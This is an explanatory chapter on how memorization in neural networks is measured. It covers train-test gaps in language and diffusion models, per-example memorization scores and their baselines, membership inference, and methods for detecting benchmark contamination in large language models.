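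On the small sample of text, weight decay reduced overfitting but had no effect on the exposure of the planted number. This differs from the result for modular addition, where strong weight decay removed the memorized errors. One possible reason is that each wrong sum conflicts with a rule the network has learned, while no rule predicts a random number in a sentence.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues studied whole training sets rather than planted secrets. They trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and measured how much of the training text each had memorized before its validation loss first rose. Larger models generally memorized a larger share.

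This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the researchers counted a token (a word or word fragment) as memorized whenever the model's first choice was correct. A model can complete "once upon a" with "time" without having seen that particular sentence. Larger models are better at predicting text in general, so the share of tokens counted as memorized would rise with model size even if the models memorized nothing. Subtracting the accuracy on held-out text from this share would correct for this, and by Feldman's identity the result would be the average memorization score.

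These two studies show that memorization can come before held-out loss starts to rise. The train-test gap can also widen before then, if training loss falls faster than held-out loss while both are still improving. Comparing the two curves may therefore reveal widespread memorization earlier than waiting for held-out loss to rise, but neither method detects a single planted secret.

In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues traced memorization in the Pythia language models back to the first steps of training (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*). They called a sequence memorized if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They split the memorized sequences into frequent ones, which occurred more than five times in the training data, and rare ones, then compared each group with control sequences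 that occurred about as often but that the model could not reproduce.

In the version with a billion weights, the average loss on the frequent memorized sequences separated from the loss on the controls after 256 training steps, and the loss on the rare ones did so after 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost twice the share for the controls. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time, so it was memorizing these passages while it was still learning the language.

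Each group had only 32 sequences, which the researchers chose by what the finished model could reproduce. Easily predicted passages are more likely to pass that test, which could explain part of the early separation. A second measurement suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation. The researchers simulated a training update on each sequence and compared its direction with the direction that would most reduce the loss on that sequence. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the frequent memorized sequences, around 0.25 for the rare ones, and about 0.18 for the controls. On average, then, training moved the model more directly toward learning a memorized sequence than a control.

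The exact-match test may also be too strict. When Eichin and colleagues repeated it on sequences that earlier work had listed as memorized, between 10% and 20% failed, usually because a few tokens differed. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers.

### When the losses part in diffusion models

In some generative models, the train-test gap is a good warning sign of memorization. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and have the network estimate the clean originals. The network with the lowest possible training loss would only be able to produce its training images, so training naturally ends in copying if it goes on long enough.

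Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained diffusion models, each with about half a billion weights, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. At regular intervals, they generated 32,768 images from each model. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

At first, training and validation loss fell together and the models produced no copies of training images. Then the losses diverged, and copies began to appear at about the same time. The divergence came later for larger training sets, roughly in proportion to their size. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. When training on 16,384 images was stopped at the point of divergence, the model produced good images and no copies.

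The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a small collection, and in a diffusion model for text, which fills in masked characters instead of removing noise. The gap probably worked well in these experiments because the training sets were small and the networks large. Most examples were at risk of memorization at about the same time, so there was little dilution.

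A model's output can drift towards its training images while it still copies almost none of them, as Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) showed in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale portraits and had them generate images from the same random noise. If two networks have learned only what faces in general look like, their images should match. The images became more alike early in training, but they began to diverge well before test loss reached its minimum, as each network's output drifted towards its own training portraits. The usual test for copies found an average rate below 0.1% at every checkpoint.

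Favero and colleagues did a similar experiment with 2,048 portraits and found nearly identical images right up to the onset of memorization. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies marked the onset differently. Training and test loss can diverge while test loss is still falling, so a marker based on the gap between them may come earlier than one based on the lowest test loss.

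The gap also depends on the amount of noise. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured it separately at each noise level, as the difference between validation and training error divided by training error. It grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets. It was widest at intermediate noise, where memorizing a particular image helps most. With very heavy noise, hardly anything of the image is left, and the best estimate is close to an average of all the training images. With very light noise, the image is still visible, so memorizing it helps little.

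Averaging over noise levels can hide a substantial gap at one of them. Suppose the training errors at three noise levels are 0.01, 0.20 and 1.00, and the validation errors are 0.01, 0.24 and 1.00. Validation error is then 20% higher than training error at the middle level, but only 3.3% higher on average.

Something similar seems to happen in rectified-flow models, a related design used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These networks learn to move from noise to an image along a straight line. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) trained one on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and held out another 25,000. The usual training loss averages over all points along the line, and its ranges for the training and held-out images overlapped almost completely throughout training.

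The network had nevertheless kept a good deal of information about its training images. Rao and Moyer tried three ways of telling them from the others. The table gives the AUROC for each, where guessing would score 50%:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for one sample of noise at one point on the line | 71.0% | 68.0% | 72.3% |
| Error after averaging the network's output over five samples | 75.1% | 70.9% | 76.4% |
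| The same, divided by the size of the image as a JPEG file | 84.9% | 79.4% | 93.0% |

The first measure, the ordinary loss at a single point, separates training images from unseen ones fairly well. The separation was clearest near the middle of the line, where noise and image are mixed about equally, which fits the finding for diffusion models. The improvement in the last row comes from correcting for how complicated each image is. Plain images have small errors and detailed ones have large errors whether or not the network trained on them, and this variation had hidden most of the effect of training. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen CIFAR-10 images, the measure identified 3.1% of the training images before the correction and 27.9% after it.

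The average losses of training and test images can differ reliably even when their ranges overlap. If the mean loss is a tenth of a standard deviation lower for training images than for test images, a single image's loss is almost useless for deciding whether it was in the training set, with an AUROC of about 53%. But with 25,000 images in each group, the difference between the means is 11 times its standard error. The average gap could thus be strong evidence that some memorization took place, even though the same losses could hardly identify which images were memorized.

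## How to score memorization example by example

A train-test gap can show that a network has memorized something, but not which examples. To find those, researchers give each example a score, which usually compares how well the network does on the example with how well it would have done without training on it. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most measures for language models make this comparison and differ mainly in how they get the second number, called the baseline. The best baselines require hundreds of extra networks, though the ones that take the least compute don't require any.

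### Hundreds of networks

To estimate the memorization score defined earlier, one could train one network with an example and another without it. But two runs differ by chance even on the same data, and every example would need its own pair of networks. Feldman and Zhang solved both problems by training many networks on random subsets of the training set and using all of them to score every example. For example *i*, the estimate is:

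score(*i*) = share right among networks trained with *i* − share right among networks trained without *i*

Suppose eight networks each train on a random half of a photo collection, and each of these photos happens to be in four of the halves:

| Photo | Right when trained with it | Right when trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Blurred cat | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
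| Rare bird | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Ship labelled "truck" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

The blurred cat scores low because most networks couldn't learn it even when they trained on it. A low score can therefore mean that an example is easy or that it is too hard.

Eight networks are far too few in practice. If both groups get a photo right half the time, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/4 + 0.25/4), or 0.35. With 400 networks trained on 25% subsets, about 100 have seen a given example and 300 haven't, so the standard error falls to 0.06 or less. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) uses only 100 networks trained on 80% subsets, so the baseline for each image comes from only about 20 networks.

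Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted the score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). Their version, counterfactual memorization, replaces the share of networks that are right with the average share of a document's tokens that the models predict correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. To see how many models the method needs, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models and compared the rankings. The rankings differed when the groups were small and began to stabilize at 192 models.

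In a collection of news articles, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student 0.28, and a stock-market notice written from a template 0.04. Very hard texts, such as garbled ones, scored low for the same reason as the blurred cat. The models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training articles and 31.1% in validation articles. The average score should equal that gap, about 0.165, but the average is a poor guide to single articles, since 85% never scored above 0.2.

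### Two networks

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reduce the number of networks to two. They split the data into random halves and train a target model on one half and a reference model on the other, with the same settings. A text from the target's half then gets a score called the target reference advantage (TRA):

TRA = average over the chosen tokens of [ln *p*(token, target) − ln *p*(token, reference)]

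Suppose the text is a letter that contains a phone number. After "Yours", both models give "sincerely" a probability of 0.9, so that token scores 0. If the target gives part of the phone number a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.001, that token scores ln 600, or 6.4. Patterns that can be learned from either half cancel out, so the score reflects what is specific to the target's half. Swapping the two models' roles gives scores for the other half.

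The expected TRA, averaged over all training tokens, equals the gap in loss. For a single text, the expected TRA is the text's counterfactual memorization, measured with log-probabilities and random halves. But one pair of models gives only a noisy estimate of it, because the estimate depends on a single split and two training runs.

The researchers studied fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, using TRA and three scores that need only one model. They fine-tuned language models on student essays with annotated personal details, invented job applications, and clinical cases with invented patient numbers. For the applications and clinical cases, they removed the source document before asking for the secret, so the model could only answer from memory. They then measured how well each score separated secrets in the training data from unseen ones.

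Averaged over the scores, memorization kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs. Stopping training at the minimum prevented much of the memorization, but not all of it. On the essays, memorization was already rising before the minimum, because learning to write essays doesn't help the model predict a phone number.

Rare secrets were memorized most. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 job applications (1%) came with a different question, which asked for the applicant's favourite number. The answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorize it. When the researchers trained a model on these 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch. When they trained on the full mixture, the ordinary applications kept lowering the average validation loss for several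 more epochs, and the model saw the 20 secrets again in each one. At the early-stopping point, the secrets' TRA was far higher in the mixture than in training on the secrets alone. The difference disappeared when secrets made up 5% to 10% of the data.

Another experiment tested whether the scores distinguish memorizing from learning a rule. The model had to give a "portal number" that a hidden rule computed from six details in the application. The model learned an easy rule within a few epochs and had memorized almost nothing when validation loss was lowest, but it memorized the numbers when the rule was too hard to find.

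Higher learning rates also led to more memorization, even among models with the same training loss. Smaller training sets also increased memorization. Model size had no consistent effect at the lowest validation loss.

A second training run can also test a whole group of examples at once. Oh and colleagues removed the 5% of tumour images that were hardest to learn, retrained their networks, and compared accuracy on those images before and after. By this test, the networks for stained slides had memorized more than the infrared ones, by 4.9 points, although the infrared networks had the wider train-test gap. The researchers conclude that the infrared networks relied more on misleading patterns shared by many training images. The test covers only the hardest images, so it doesn't rule out memorization among the other 95%.

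### One network

With a single language model, the simplest test is to give it the start of a training text and see how likely it is to produce the rest. This test wrongly flags common text. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, correct for this by comparing the ending's probability after its own beginning with its average probability after random beginnings from the training data:

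ratio = *P*(ending | its own beginning) / average *P*(ending | random beginning)

Under the stricter test, a text counts as memorized if both the probability in the numerator and the ratio are above chosen thresholds. The passage "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which ends with the name of a well-known figure in the Watergate scandal, had a low ratio of 3.0, compared with 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club". In the largest models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the simple test had flagged failed the stricter one. Even in a collection of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

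To validate the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model without each of 50 Wikipedia passages in turn. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. That supports using the ratio to rank passages, but 50 passages are too few to show how often it misclassifies them. The share of passages that fails also depends on the threshold for the ratio, which the researchers set for each model using sequences that are easy to predict.

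The ratio corrects for endings that are common after any prompt, but it can't distinguish memorizing an answer from computing it with a rule. A network that adds perfectly modulo 113 gives 37 a probability of 1 after "100 + 50", and an average probability of 1/113 after random pairs of numbers. Its ratio is therefore 113, the same as for a complete lookup table, so no threshold on the ratio can separate the two. The memorization score for that pair would be 0 if the network learns to add even when the pair is left out of training.

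Other one-network scores use the course of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one called cumulative sample loss, which is an example's average loss over all *T* epochs:

cumulative loss(*i*) = (1/*T*) × [loss on *i* after epoch 1 + … + loss on *i* after epoch *T*]

The idea is that networks quickly learn examples that resemble many others, so a high average loss suggests that an example had to be memorized. According to *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), related measures of how quickly and reliably a network learns an example correlate strongly with the memorization score, but each has its own scale, so their values can't be compared. These measures can also make a difficult example look memorized. The blurred cat would have a high cumulative loss, although most networks never memorized it.

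### Capacity to memorize

Two other methods use random labels, but they measure how easily a network could memorize something rather than which training answers it has memorized.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each training image a second, random label and add a second readout that learns to predict it. The rest of the network trains only on the true labels, so the extra readout doesn't affect it. Its accuracy shows how well the activations distinguish individual training images:

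random-label accuracy = share of training images whose random label the extra readout predicts correctly

For an image network trained on ImageNet, the extra readout reached about 70% accuracy. The readout might have memorized the labels without much help from the network, so the researchers also trained it on the activations of an untrained network, and it failed to fit the labels. It also got almost none right when they attached it after the first layer, and did better after deeper layers. Dropout and weight decay both lowered its accuracy, as expected if it measures capacity.

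Becker and colleagues then trained networks to make the random labels harder to predict. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it could reduce random-label accuracy to chance but didn't improve test accuracy, so making a network less able to predict random labels doesn't always help it generalize.

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure how readily a network learns new random labels. At regular points in training, they make a copy of the network, update it once on a small batch of randomly labelled images, and record how much the loss on that batch falls. The average fall after *t* measurements is the network's susceptibility:

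susceptibility(*t*) = (1/*t*) × sum over the measurements of (loss before the update − loss after it)

The copy is then discarded, so ordinary training continues unaffected. To illustrate the idea, the researchers taught two networks to call a picture of a deer a cat. The network trained on correct labels needed 99 updates, while the one trained on data with 50% label noise needed two.

Susceptibility was tested on many image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. It correlated at 0.884 with accuracy on the wrongly labelled training images, where a network can match the wrong labels only by memorizing them. Susceptibility can also help to choose between networks when nobody knows which labels are wrong. Networks with high training accuracy and low susceptibility had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% for networks chosen using the true labels.

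Neither method can show that a particular training answer is memorized. Susceptibility is one number for the whole network. The extra readout gives a result for each image, but only shows that the network's activations make that image recognizable. A network that adds perfectly could have activations distinct enough for an extra readout to learn random labels, even if the network had memorized no sums.

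### The baseline decides what counts

If the reference model is poorly chosen, a score can mostly measure something other than memorization. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* with OLMo 2, a language model whose developer has published its training data and several training runs. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the text with one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The two documents in each pair were matched for source, length and difficulty. They used the developer's original run as the reference model.

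One insertion of a research paper raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0232 more than its partner's. Neither model had trained on the partners, but they also scored 0.0421 higher under the new model than under the reference model, probably because the new model had trained on so many other papers. Almost two thirds of an inserted paper's total gain of about 0.065 therefore didn't come from training on that paper. Without the partners, the whole gain would have looked like memorization. TRA largely avoids this problem because random halves contain similar numbers of each kind of document.

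The table shows how well the score separates documents the researchers inserted once from those they left out, with each reference model. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, at the 5% significance level.

| Reference model | AUROC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (log-probability alone) | 0.519 | – |
| Same model before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
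| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference model, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The score can therefore provide good evidence across a dozen well-matched pairs but little evidence about any single document.

An earlier version of the same model is an easy reference to obtain, but it may already have learned the text from another source. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that a model reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions in one collection almost word for word. A version from before it trained on that collection reproduced 1.2%. Some of those functions may be standard code that any good model would write, while others may have near-copies in earlier training data. Comparing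 the two versions excludes both kinds from what counts as memorized, although the model could well have memorized the near-copies.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. The researchers ran the generated functions on test inputs and found that between 0.3% and 3.4% of the training functions, depending on the model and data, had reappeared in rewritten form. The rewritten versions behaved like the originals but shared too little text with them to count as matches under the usual comparison, and the reference model had not produced an equivalent.

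### Near-duplicates and seeds

Near-duplicates push the memorization score towards zero, just as exact copies do. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,000 language models, each fine-tuned on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions with five versions of the answer each, which differed by a word or two. The score is the reduction in loss from training on a record, and text overlap runs from 0 to 1:

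| Records | Score | Overlap between the model's answer and the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The records with near-duplicates scored about a third as high, but the models reproduced them much more accurately. Anyone using the score to look for privacy risks would have checked the wrong records first. The researchers suggest also measuring how much each of the other records helps with a given one. For unique records, the most helpful record was on average 9.1 times as helpful as the second most helpful, compared with 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates.

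Near-duplicates in the training set lower an example's score, and they lower it more when the subsets are larger. For example, if the order-blind table for addition modulo 113 has both (100, 50) and (50, 100) in its training set, leaving out only the first pair gives that pair a score of 0. With random 70% subsets, the second pair is also missing from 30% of the subsets that lack the first, so the score is about 0.30. With 25% subsets it is 0.74. The score reaches 0.99 only when both pairs are left out together, so it is best to group near-duplicates before drawing the subsets.

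Seeds also add noise, since networks that differ only in their seeds can memorize different things. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports results for a language model fine-tuned on the same clinical notes with three seeds. The AUROC for telling training notes from unseen ones was 0.88 with one seed and 0.83 with the other two, but the five scoring methods ranked in the same order each time. In the OLMo 2 experiment, by contrast, changing the seed made little difference to the average log-probability of a whole document. More noise came from the inserted text affecting some unseen documents much more than others.

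Adding reference models doesn't remove the noise in the model under test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used 128 reference models to judge whether a text had been in a model's training data. Doubling that number improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. For many training texts, the chance of a correct judgment was close to 50%, and the result could flip when the researchers changed the seed or the model under test. A score averaged over hundreds of networks is more stable, but it measures what a training procedure tends to memorize, which may differ from what a particular network memorized.

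A high score also doesn't mean that a model can reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues' method ranked texts by how likely they were to be training data, and 713 of the top 1,000 were in the training set. But the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing even the easiest of these to extract. The log-probability behind such scores can rise a lot while the text remains very unlikely. If training raises the probability of a phone number from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-probability rises by 6.9, but the model will still almost never produce it.

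## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

Computing a train-test gap requires knowing which examples a network trained on. For most large language models, only the developer has that information. Outsiders test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect training text. If the questions end up in the training data, which is called contamination, a score that looks like test accuracy is partly training accuracy.

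Detection methods can fail even when the training data are known. OLMo 2's training data included the official training questions of two mathematics benchmarks but not the test questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that no detection method reliably distinguished the two sets. One reason is that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style.

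Researchers therefore create their own comparison between data a model was trained on and data it was not. They write new questions, alter old ones, check whether the model can complete a question from its opening, or plant texts in the training data.

### New questions for an old benchmark

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, published by OpenAI in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 similar problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers kept these problems private, so the models they tested could not have trained on them. A model that solves GSM8K problems only because it has seen them should do worse on GSM1k.

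The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a given number of steps and wrote new ones that needed the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this test and a final quality check. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

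Three checks found little difference between the sets:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data were older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is weak, because such early models solve few problems of this kind and so have few points to lose.

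In tests between April and July 2024, the models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. We can infer little about current models from these drops, since the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024. Even the models with clear drops could do more than repeat answers. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

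Equal scores on GSM8K and on new problems like it don't show that a model never trained on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and its developer is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of that model's training data alone.

A drop doesn't prove contamination either. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on, so the researchers compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the text of GSM8K. The rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also raise a GSM8K score by training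 on similar problems, in which case the model has generalized, but narrowly.

A newer study, *VeRA* (2026), generates new versions of existing problems by keeping the computation and changing the inputs. It tested 16 models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, average accuracy fell from 79.2% on the originals to 72.1% on the new versions, and every model did worse. The drop was about twice as large for the 2024 problems, which had been public for longer. That fits with contamination, but 30 problems are a small sample. The 95% interval for the 2025 drop, 4.3 to 9.8 points, accounts for differences between models but not for the choice of problems.

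### Altered questions

Matching new questions to old ones is easier when a program can write both. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Changing Bob's statement to "at least one of us is a knave" reverses the solution. He can't be lying, because then both would be knights, so he is a knight and Ann is a knave.

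A model that has memorized the answer to the original puzzle will get the altered one wrong. Xie and colleagues turn this into a score:

score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a small change

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and fails 36 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which means it solves 36% of all the puzzles only in their original form. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0.

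The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. Scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Scores were generally lower on test puzzles, which the models had never seen in any form. Changing a puzzle's logic exposed more memorization than rewording it did.

Memorization and reasoning grew together as Llama3-8B trained for longer. Its memorization score on the training puzzles rose, while the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a change fell. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share, and accuracy also rose. Suppose a model at first solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those when they are altered, which gives a score of 0.24. If it later solves all of them and fails half when they are altered, its score rises to 0.50, but the share of puzzles it solves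 in both forms also rises, from 6% to 50%.

The models also improved on puzzles with more or fewer people than those they had trained on. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked reasoning, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. A high score on this measure therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that a model can't reason.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to recent models that write software. They repeated a test called MaxxBench, which slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These models may have been fitted too closely to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

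### What a drop proves

A control helps to separate the two explanations. This is a model of similar ability that has not trained on the old questions. Take an invented case in which a model falls from 92% on the old questions to 84% on the new ones, while the control falls from 92% to 87%:

adjusted drop = (92 − 84) − (92 − 87) = 8 − 5 = 3 points

The control model's 5-point drop can't come from memorizing the old questions, so it suggests that the new ones are harder. That leaves only 3 points of the tested model's 8-point drop as evidence of memorization. If each set has 1,000 questions and the four scores vary independently, the standard error of this 3-point difference is about 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7, so the difference could be due to chance. The true standard error may be smaller, because both models answer the same questions.

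Good controls are hard to find. A model from before the benchmark's release is usually much weaker than the model being tested, so the same increase in difficulty may lower its score by a different amount. Another option is to test the same model on a different benchmark. *VeRA* uses Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems but much less widely used.

A large drop in accuracy on newer problems can have little to do with memorized answers. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with training data up to July 2024 on AIME problems. The model scored 58.5% on problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on problems from 2025, a drop of 21.8 points. But it finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and only 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the older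 problems and every time on the new ones.

The clearest sign of memorization was that, among the problems on which the model did not finish its reasoning, it still got 6.6% of the older ones right but none of the new ones. Since it left 38% of the older problems unfinished, these correct answers account for about 2.5 of the 21.8 points (0.38 × 6.6). Even this difference could be chance, because the model left only 19 of the 30 new problems unfinished, and with a 6.6% chance on each, it would get none right 27% of the time. Memorized solutions may also have helped it finish some older problems, so 2.5 points is not an upper limit.

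A model that relies on a brittle rule can also fail on altered questions, even if it hasn't memorized the answers. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score rose to about 0.8. The model may have kept assuming that knights tell the truth, which it could have learned from thousands of other texts without storing the answer to any particular puzzle. Subtracting a control's drop in accuracy doesn't remove this effect if the control's rules are less brittle.

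A model may have memorized test questions even if its score does not drop when they are reworded, because it can recognize the meaning and repeat the stored answer. A search of the training data for exact copies will also miss reworded ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, warn that paraphrases used as supposedly unseen controls can introduce their own distortions. Changing a question so that the right answer also changes is safer, but even that fails if the training data contain many altered versions.

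A difference in difficulty between public and private questions can mask contamination as well as be mistaken for it. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. The 28 models tested scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions. Contamination should have raised those scores, so the public questions may be harder, which could mask a small amount of contamination.

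*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark creators pick some questions at random and hold them back from the start. The published and held-back questions are then equally hard on average and don't need to be matched later. Widely used benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU have no such held-back set.

### Completing a question from its opening

A more direct test is to ask whether the model can reproduce the benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they completed the rest exactly:

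| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after both models, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Mathematical ability doesn't enable a model to guess the missing 40% of a question, so the contrast is strong evidence that Qwen had trained on MATH-500.

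The test needs a comparison with newer questions because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen completed 16.7% of the questions exactly and Llama 10%, although neither could have trained on them. Tiwari and colleagues corrected for endings that are likely after any beginning for the same reason.

The contamination explained why reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, had improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Random rewards did little for Llama. The improvement could have meant that Qwen was so good at mathematics that any training helped, or that the training was making it easier for Qwen to retrieve memorized answers.

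To decide between these explanations, Wu and colleagues built a clean dataset called RandomCalculation. A program combines random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to work out. On the 5-step and 10-step problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. These results support the contamination explanation. But RandomCalculation tests plain arithmetic rather than competition problems, and its rewards gave partial credit for near misses, so contamination was not the only difference from MATH-500.

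Qin and colleagues found that some recent models reproduce benchmark questions without being given any part of them. They tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and the researchers let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the benchmark's order. In one case, it copied the misspelling "examble".

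The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the correct answer. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. The table gives percentages:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
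| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The recalculation is harsh, however, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It cuts ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 100% to 3.7%, which is unlikely to be a fair estimate of its programming ability.

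An exact match isn't always evidence of contamination. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that is given one can often write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark. A model with no matches may still have trained on the questions, since it may not write them out and the count excludes paraphrases.

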